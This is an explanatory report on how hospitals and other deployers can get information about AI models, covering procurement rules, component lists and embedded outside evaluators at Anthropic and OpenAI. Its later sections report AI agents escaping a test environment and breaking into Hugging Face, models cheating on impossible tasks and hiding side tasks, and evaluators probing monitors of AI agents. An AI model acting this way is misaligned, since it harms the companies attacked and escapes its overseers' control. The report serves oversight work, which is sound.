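The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. In October, the health department's technology office finalised a rule called HTI-5. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 of the 60 requirements for certification. The office had proposed to remove 34 and kept more than half of those, but it did not keep the label requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) says the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the label current.

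The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. It expects the whole rule, including dropping the label, to save $1.55 billion. Most public comments opposed dropping the label, and some commenters pointed out that its real readers were the hospital teams that choose software and check its safety. Their argument seems stronger, because those teams can use the label even if clinicians rarely open it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

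Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals now write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. This should be fairly easy to negotiate at first, since developers have already prepared the documents. It will get harder as developers release tools that never had a label.

### What the federal government asks for

The federal government has more bargaining power than any hospital, so its requests are a useful guide to what a buyer might get. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in December 2025, tells agencies what to request when they buy a language model. It carries out an executive order that requires such models to be truthful and politically neutral, so the requests focus on bias and accuracy.

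Every agency must request the acceptable-use policy, the model, system or data cards, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. Leading developers publish most of this anyway. For more sensitive uses, an agency can ask for more:

- training steps that affect the accuracy of the answers;
- the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond, and the kinds of output that filters block;
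- the results and methods of bias tests, with scores for honesty and accuracy;
- any changes the seller made to another company's model.

Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where possible. This division makes sense because an agency can judge a model's accuracy from test results but would struggle to do so from the weights. The second list would also suit a hospital if tests for clinical errors replaced those for political bias.

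OMB expects some requests to fail because agencies often buy through resellers or get a model as part of a larger product. What they can learn then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. Hospitals have the same problem and much smaller budgets.

OMB tells agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that after the sale an agency can end the contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation. This is the memo's most useful idea for other buyers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) followed with a letter to its own buyers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

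### Are confidential documents franker?

Developers can argue that confidentiality improves documentation. When a company publishes a weakness, competitors, journalists and attackers learn of it too, so lawyers tone down the text before release. The company can be more specific if it tells only its customers. SOC 2 reports offer some support for this, because the confidential version lists the controls that failed and the public version leaves out the detailed results.

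The experience of banks is less encouraging, since vendors gave them vague documents even though the banks could have kept them confidential. The vendors may have been vague partly because they feared lawsuits, a fear that an NDA does not remove. Deployers may also prefer not to know about a model's problems, because a hospital that reads that a model has trouble with drug names and uses it anyway will find it harder to blame the developer later.

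The contract can shift these incentives. A developer that guarantees its model has no serious flaws has a reason to keep quiet about the ones it knows. If it instead guarantees that its list of known flaws is accurate and complete, it takes a bigger legal risk by hiding a flaw than by admitting it. The second promise is easier to keep, because no developer can honestly promise a language model without flaws.

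Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid in their documentation when someone independent has checked it or when they are penalized for leaving things out. On its own, an NDA removes only one reason to be vague.

### Where the contract fails

A clinic with 20 doctors will usually get the developer's standard terms, because the sale is too small for the salesperson to involve lawyers. Rules like HTI-1 helped small buyers most because they gave them the same label as the largest hospital chain. Without such a rule, small deployers could bargain through a purchasing group, as many American hospitals already do for supplies, under an NDA that covers all its members.

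Deployers can detect rare errors more easily by pooling their test results, but only if their contracts let them share those results. Suppose the model confuses two drugs in one letter out of 10,000, and ten hospitals check 1,000 letters each. Each hospital has about a 10% chance of seeing an error, and one that does may well dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the ten have a 63% chance of seeing at least one error, and 30 hospitals would have a 95% chance.

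Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is an example of a buyer that knew about problems other buyers didn't. It is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, which became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Nonalgorithmic also reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. Other customers of those vendors would have wanted to know this, and public-records laws would not have helped them if the buyer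 had been a private insurer.

A deployer that receives a figure under an NDA usually can't check it any better than a reader of a public system card can. It can test claims about ordinary use, as bank supervisors recommend, but not a claim about how many failures the developer found and fixed. For claims like that, it has to rely on an auditor or on the threat of demanding its money back.

**Bans on testing or publishing.** Database companies have used such bans for decades. After tests by David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin in 1983 showed Oracle's database performing poorly, Oracle barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Other companies copied the restriction, now called the DeWitt clause. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, developers of certified health-record software generally can't stop customers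 from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. The law should help a hospital that wants to report errors by a tool inside its record system, but probably not one that uses a general-purpose model directly.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that AI developers' terms of service discouraged independent safety research. Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which can violate the terms and lead the developer to suspend the tester's account. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

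OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. In 2025 it also offered rewards for breaking ChatGPT's biological safeguards, but it selected the testers and put their prompts and findings under an NDA. Such programmes help the developer fix flaws, but deployers don't learn what the flaws were.

A hospital that can negotiate should get written permission to test the model from a named account, so that the developer doesn't mistake the tests for an attempt to copy the model. It should also get written permission to tell other hospitals about any errors it finds.

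## Component lists in software and their extension to AI models

A hospital that negotiates its own contract also has to write its own questions, and someone has to read the documents that answer them. For flaws in borrowed code, the software industry has a standard machine-readable document called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software.

Programs contain a lot of code written by other people. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. On average, each JavaScript project's own list contained 1,143 outside components. The programmers had chosen only about a tenth of these directly, and the rest were included because the chosen components depended on them.

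### What the list contains

In 2021 the US government set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM): each component's supplier, name, version, identifier and relationship to other components, plus the list's author and date. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies replaced these with the 17 fields in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The additions include the component's licence, the author's digital signature and a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

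Vendors normally generate the list with a tool that reads the files in which programmers declare the components they use and, ideally, a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything installed. Other tools examine the finished program. Most lists use the SPDX or CycloneDX format.

The buyer loads the list into a program that looks up each component's identifier in a database of known flaws, such as OSV.dev. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched for setuptools, a common Python component. The database returned two flaws for version 77.0.3, but all six on record when they left out the version, which would have left a buyer to work out which ones mattered.

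### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java component that programs use to keep logs. On 10 December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, soon named Log4Shell. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to get a server to log a certain piece of text, as Protiviti's *Looking Forward* explains. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, and many of the organisations running them didn't know they contained it.

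Suppose a hospital runs 300 programs and has an SBOM for each. It can search them all for Log4j in a few minutes. If 40 contain a vulnerable version, the hospital can disconnect the most exposed ones, press the vendors for a fix and leave the other 260 programs alone. It can also repeat the search as the advice changes. Synopsys lists four releases with fixes in quick succession, from 2.15.0 to 2.17.1, so the exact version mattered.

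Without the lists, the hospital has to scan its own machines and write to 300 vendors, some of whom don't know the answer either. According to HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations*, one US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on Log4j, which is more than 16 years of work for one full-time employee.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed the episode for the US government, canvassed nearly 80 organisations. Unlike the imaginary hospital with 300 lists, none had used software inventories to find vulnerable copies of Log4j, according to FedScoop. Some had no SBOMs, partly because the industry had not settled on standard formats. Friedman (2022) noted in *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional* that groups representing organisations with SBOMs also reported no use of them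 to find Log4j. The organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j, which an SBOM can show, and had the staff and procedures to act quickly.

### Notices about whether a flaw matters

A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk, since the vendor might have removed the part of Log4j that the attack relied on, for example. The vendor can tell customers this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, which identifies the product and the flaw and gives a status: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. If 25 of the hospital's 40 vendors sent "not affected" notices, the hospital could concentrate on the other 15.

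The hospital usually has to take such a notice on trust, because the status depends on how the vendor's private code uses the component. A vendor that declares itself unaffected also avoids the cost of an urgent fix. A digital signature confirms who sent the notice, but not that the notice is accurate.

Some tools produce VEX reports automatically, but their results differ widely. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven of them on 48 containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The tools' totals ranged from 191 vulnerabilities to 18,680. The two most similar tools had 69% of their combined findings in common, and no group of five had more than 3.4% in common. The main cause seemed to be that the tools use different databases. This suggests that a buyer who checks a component list against only one database may miss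 many vulnerabilities. The study didn't test notices that vendors write themselves, which can draw on knowledge of the product.

### What the law requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 made SBOMs part of the plan for federal software purchasing. The rules that followed were weaker. Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software* describes a 2022 OMB memorandum that told agencies to collect an attestation from every software producer, but an SBOM only "as needed". In an attestation, the producer declares that it follows certain secure development practices, without the outside audit that a SOC 2 report requires.

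OMB withdrew the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026, complaining of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Steve Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, arguing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the standard anyway. Each agency now decides for itself whether the risk justifies asking for an attestation or an SBOM. CISA's new minimum elements don't change this, because they are only guidance.

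The European Union, by contrast, will require SBOMs from manufacturers of products with digital elements. Its Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, and as adopted, most of its duties, including this one, apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the manufacturer's programmers chose directly. Log4j was often a lower-level dependency, so an SBOM could meet this minimum and still omit it. In its 2026 guidance, CISA asks for dependencies at every level.

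Under the European rules, a manufacturer must give the list to a market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request, but doesn't have to publish it, according to the guide *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. A hospital that wants the list will still need to ask for it in the contract.

### How accurate the lists are

Two large studies from 2026 give little support for CISA's claim that the tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". CISA made the claim in its 2026 document to explain one of the document's changes.

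Bhuiyan and colleagues compared four popular tools. They established the true list of components for 600 of their projects, mostly by using each programming language's own software to work out what the project needed. They then calculated the share of those components that each tool found.

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| Microsoft | 66% | 98% | 80% |
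| Trivy | 32% | 55% | 27% |
| Syft | 34% | 37% | 40% |

Log4j is a Java component, so on these averages Microsoft's tool would very probably have listed it, while GitHub's would more likely than not have missed it. The JavaScript figures are somewhat inflated because the study included only projects with lockfiles. The tools also listed components that the projects didn't contain. In Python projects, on average, fewer than half of the entries on any tool's list were correct.

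CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the flawed component isn't on the product's component list, but it would be dangerous to conclude this with most of these tools.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, used six tools to generate component lists for 3,287 projects in October 2024 and again with newer versions of the tools a year later, producing 55,444 lists. Pairs of tools agreed on an average of 8% to 13% of packages in the first round, depending on the programming language, and 7% to 9% in the second. New and old versions of the same tool agreed on only about half of the packages, so a vendor that updates its tool may send customers a very different list for unchanged software.

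Some of this disagreement comes from a strict matching rule. One pair of tools agreed on 76% of packages in C and C++ projects by name alone, but on only 3% when a match also required some agreement on version or identifier. Most pairs, though, had low agreement even by name alone.

Both studies ran the tools on public source code. A vendor that generates the list while building its own product has better information, so a careful vendor's list should be better than the ones in these studies. But simply running a standard tool may not be enough. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of JavaScript and Rust projects, found that some lists came out empty when a project had no lockfile, and warned that manufacturers could break the Cyber Resilience Act this way without being able to tell. A buyer with a copy of the program can run its own scan to look for missing components.

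There is less evidence on whether organisations use the lists. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy, but an organisation can have a strategy without ever searching a list. The Log4j review is better evidence of use because it covered what organisations did in an emergency.

### The vendors' objections

Vendors worry that an SBOM reveals how they designed their product. This worry has some basis in European law, which can protect a combination of public components as a trade secret. But the list doesn't contain the vendor's own code or show in detail how the pieces work together. A vendor that shares it discloses much less than Huawei did when it let British inspectors examine its source code. The vendor can also share the list under an NDA. CISA accepts access controls as long as customers can still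 load the list into trusted security tools.

They also worry that attackers would use the lists to find weaknesses. A list of outdated components would help someone planning to break into a particular hospital. A list would have made less difference with Log4Shell, because attackers could send the malicious text to servers all over the internet and see which ones responded. Attackers can also scan products themselves, and anyone can export lists for many open-source projects from GitHub, which is how Bhuiyan and colleagues got theirs. None of these studies measured whether publishing lists leads to more attacks. Even if it does, an NDA would largely meet this objection too.

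### Lists for AI models

A program that drafts discharge letters is software, so an ordinary SBOM should already cover its libraries, including those that load and run the model. Newer versions of both formats can also describe the model itself. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking such lists, explains that the model's entry can include a model card and that the list can show training datasets as separate components. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has one profile for AI and another for datasets, with fields for limitations, test metrics and known bias.

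In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI SBOM, which are voluntary. They include each model's producer, version, hash, known limitations and lineage, meaning the earlier model it came from. For each dataset, they include its origin, the way its creators collected and processed it, its licence and whether it contains sensitive data. Much of the ordinary SBOM's usefulness carries over to these entries:

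| Entry | What a hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| Software libraries | Match them to a database of known flaws |
| Base model | Test for problems that other users of the same base model have reported |
| Model version and hash | Rerun its own test cases when either changes |
| Datasets | Find out whether a dataset that turns out to contain private or illegal material went into the model |

The hash is useful only to someone who has the file. If the software company uses a closed model over the internet, it can't calculate the hash, and the G7 guidance tells it to mark the value as unknown. CISA says that online services change so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both sides.

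The larger difficulty is that a component list can't show a model's most important faults. OSV.dev can report a flaw in setuptools 77.0.3 because every product with that version contains the same faulty code. But if a base model confuses two drugs, fine-tuning may remove the fault or make it worse. A hospital using the fine-tuned model can't tell which from the list, so it has to test the model. A VEX notice for such a fault would also have to rely on test results, because nobody can tell from the code whether the model has the fault. A vendor can replace Log4j with a fixed version, but a developer may have to retrain a model to undo the effect of a bad dataset.

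There is also no widely used database that links specific versions of datasets to their known faults. Auditors who found child-abuse images in open training sets reported them in papers, not in a register that a hospital's software could search. The G7 list has no field for a dataset's known faults, and its vulnerability field for models and systems holds only a link, for example to the provider's own security page. Its performance measures cover matters such as uptime and resistance to attack, but not whether the answers are correct. SPDX does have a field for known bias, but it can hold only what whoever writes the list knows and is willing to admit.

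An AI component list also covers information that developers guard more closely than the names of libraries. For example, the G7 elements suggest listing the number of parameters and call for the origins of datasets, which xAI went to court to keep secret. Developers will probably leave many of these fields blank.

Under CISA's rule for blank fields, the author of an SBOM should state whether it doesn't know the missing information or is withholding it. If the software company followed this rule and marked the training datasets as withheld, the hospital could ask for them under an NDA, but if it marked them as unknown, the hospital would have to go to the model's developer.

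## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

A developer that won't release a document may still let an outsider read it at its offices. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with access like an employee's, and then reports their findings. A deployer such as a hospital never sees the secret material, but it can learn what an independent reader concluded from it.

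Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing have long had on-site inspectors. They date the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems to March 2026. In that assessment, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

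### From the choice of evaluator to the published report

The developer chooses the evaluator, even for the yearly audit that Illinois's SB 315 requires. (Government institutes also test models, on different terms.) The developer and the evaluator then agree on a scope, meaning the questions, systems and dates the evaluator will examine. A deployer should read the scope before the findings, because the evaluator has not checked anything outside it.

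Access can include internal systems, documents and conversations with staff. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and they want the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Working on site partly benefits the developer, since evaluators can study sensitive files without taking copies away. But they may also see secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and imposing a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

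Evaluators differ on whether they take payment from developers. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments, though Anthropic has given it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks for a market rate but refuses fees that depend on the result, as it explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Neither policy makes an evaluator fully independent, because a paid evaluator may want another contract and even an unpaid one needs the developer to grant it access again.

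The evaluator then shows the developer a draft. The developer can correct mistakes and ask for redactions, and under some agreements it can block the whole report. Deployers see only what the evaluator publishes after this review. A hospital that wants to know more can ask the evaluator, but the evaluator's NDA with the developer will usually prevent a useful answer.

### METR's review of the sabotage report

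METR's most fully documented review shows how redaction works in practice, although METR worked through documents and messages rather than from Anthropic's offices. Anthropic had written a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR an unredacted draft on 11 February 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent back its criticisms two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, which led METR to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

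In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March, the reviewers applied four tests to the passages Anthropic planned to redact:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reason it gave fit the passage?
- **Balance:** does the redaction strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
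- **Materiality:** does the missing text bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

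A wrong label on one passage is a small fault, but only someone who had read the passage could have found it. Hattingh worried that, under the state laws, nobody would be able to contest an unfounded redaction. METR couldn't overrule Anthropic either, but it could tell readers which reasons for redaction were accurate.

The redactions mattered less than the evidence that Anthropic never put in the report. METR learned a good deal from private correspondence, and this changed several of its judgements. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that information out.

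| What METR wanted to know | What Anthropic told it privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward the model for seeking power? | More results from an automated scan of the training tasks, and from a human check of the 4% that the scan had missed | Reduced a significant criticism to a minor one |
| Why did the model refuse fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models? | Information about the cause | Withdrew a minor criticism |
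| When the model cheated on impossible tasks, did its written reasoning show it? | It generally did | Withdrew a minor criticism |
| How well could the model carry out a hidden side task? | The experiments had flaws, and the model probably did worse than reported | Worried slightly less about this ability, and slightly more about errors in other experiments |
| How similar was the model to the previous one? | Details of the changes in scale and training | Doubted that the previous model's good behaviour was strong evidence about the new one |

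The private evidence didn't always favor Anthropic. The hidden-task experiment is the most useful example for a deployer, because METR's review disclosed that a score in the system card was probably wrong, which a hospital that read only the system card would not have known.

METR made one of its better criticisms without any secret information. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own system card, five of the 16 had at first called this likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

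METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its conclusion depended partly on evidence that anyone could check.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the published review or veto the entire review. METR also reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how the model had changed. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if no report had appeared. METR hoped that later agreements would drop the veto.

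### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, sets out the terms. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the raw text of their reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. It did not pay the investigators. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as relevant. It excluded the following questions:

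- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the break-in extended;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly;
- whether its planned fixes would work.

The excluded questions are probably the important ones for customers. A company that stores its models at Hugging Face would want to know how far the break-in extended, and a hospital that plans to use OpenAI's agents would want to know whether the fixes work. The period chosen for the investigation also left out related activity that, as OpenAI later disclosed, began in May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the inquiry, but METR and Redwood didn't see it beforehand or check its claims. Their investigation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's report is accurate.

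Charnock and colleagues further report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much to read. Five people reading ten hours a day for six days would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The defence is that this was an urgent inquiry into one incident, which the investigators never presented as an audit of OpenAI. Greenblatt calls the release of raw transcripts an excellent precedent. That view has some basis, because developers seldom show outsiders a model's unedited reasoning. The investigators also stated plainly what they had excluded, so a careful reader could tell which questions remained open. An agreement to examine the safeguards later would have answered much of the criticism.

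### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

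In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considered METR too small and too close to the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

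More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to accept these conditions:

- evaluators have editorial control and no other significant business with the developer;
- each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree;
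- evaluators publish their methods, evidence and terms, and the developer can redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security;
- evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that the field had no standards for access or reporting and no settled way of funding evaluations. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it understands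 deployers' problems better than most evaluators, but it also has a commercial interest in that adoption. A deployer should ask what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

### The argument over publication

The pledges left open who would decide what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In private the two companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once.

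The developers' fear is reasonable, because an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) has described two attacks on its systems. In March attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. On-site work reduces this risk because the most sensitive files can stay on the developer's machines.

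*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say so if it made large cuts.

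Anthropic's policy on new firms seems the wrong way round. If Anthropic blocked a report, an established firm could complain publicly and people would probably listen, but a new firm has less standing and needs the contract more. Anthropic may be right that new firms make more mistakes, but it could correct those by commenting on drafts and publishing a reply, without the power to approve reports.

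Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company offered this instead of publishing information that was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions but had given up its veto over METR's conclusions. The arrangement gave METR, at least, what it had said in March that it wanted.

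OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo and the research lab Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its task needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

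Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

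Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, and an attested statement is more useful to readers than an anonymous one. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from employees who contradict the company, and talking to such employees is among the main reasons for placing evaluators inside a developer.

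### When most of the evidence stays secret

METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, two months before the announcement. By 29 October it had devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

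METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, and that METR's estimate from one index of test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the scores.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could not always describe a redaction clearly, because a clear description would have revealed the secret.

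The withheld evidence mattered much more here than in the March review. METR first used the four tests in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which is a third point of comparison.

| METR's report | What Anthropic withheld | Importance to METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Material in two places: the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, and its differences from Opus 4.1 |
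| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Little influence |
| November 2026, on the speed of Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | High |

The change of subject explains much of the difference. Reviewers can argue about whether a model would sabotage its developer mostly from tests of its behaviour, which reveal little about how to build one. But evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research consists largely of details about how the company does that research. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that there can be arguments and redactions when evidence of risk overlaps with intellectual property in this way.

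Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. A competitor that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace might do the same. This reason is commercial, but it is also partly about safety if rapid progress is itself dangerous, as Amodei has argued.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Since a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence even in confidence, a hospital is unlikely to get access to it.

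### Proposed standards

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes standardising assessments around specific claims, so that readers know what to expect. The developer states a safety claim, such as that training did not reward the model for deceiving its developers, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it and reports publicly. A deployer can then see which claims withstood testing and which nobody tested. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes this form. However, a developer may offer only claims it expects to pass, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

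*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best practice when the paper was written in January 2026, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for leading models in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

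The scale would help deployers because the phrase "independently assessed" currently covers anything from a few days with selected transcripts to months inside a company. It would also show that no audit available today can rule out that the developer deceived the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A hospital could use the list to check whether an assessment still applied after an update.

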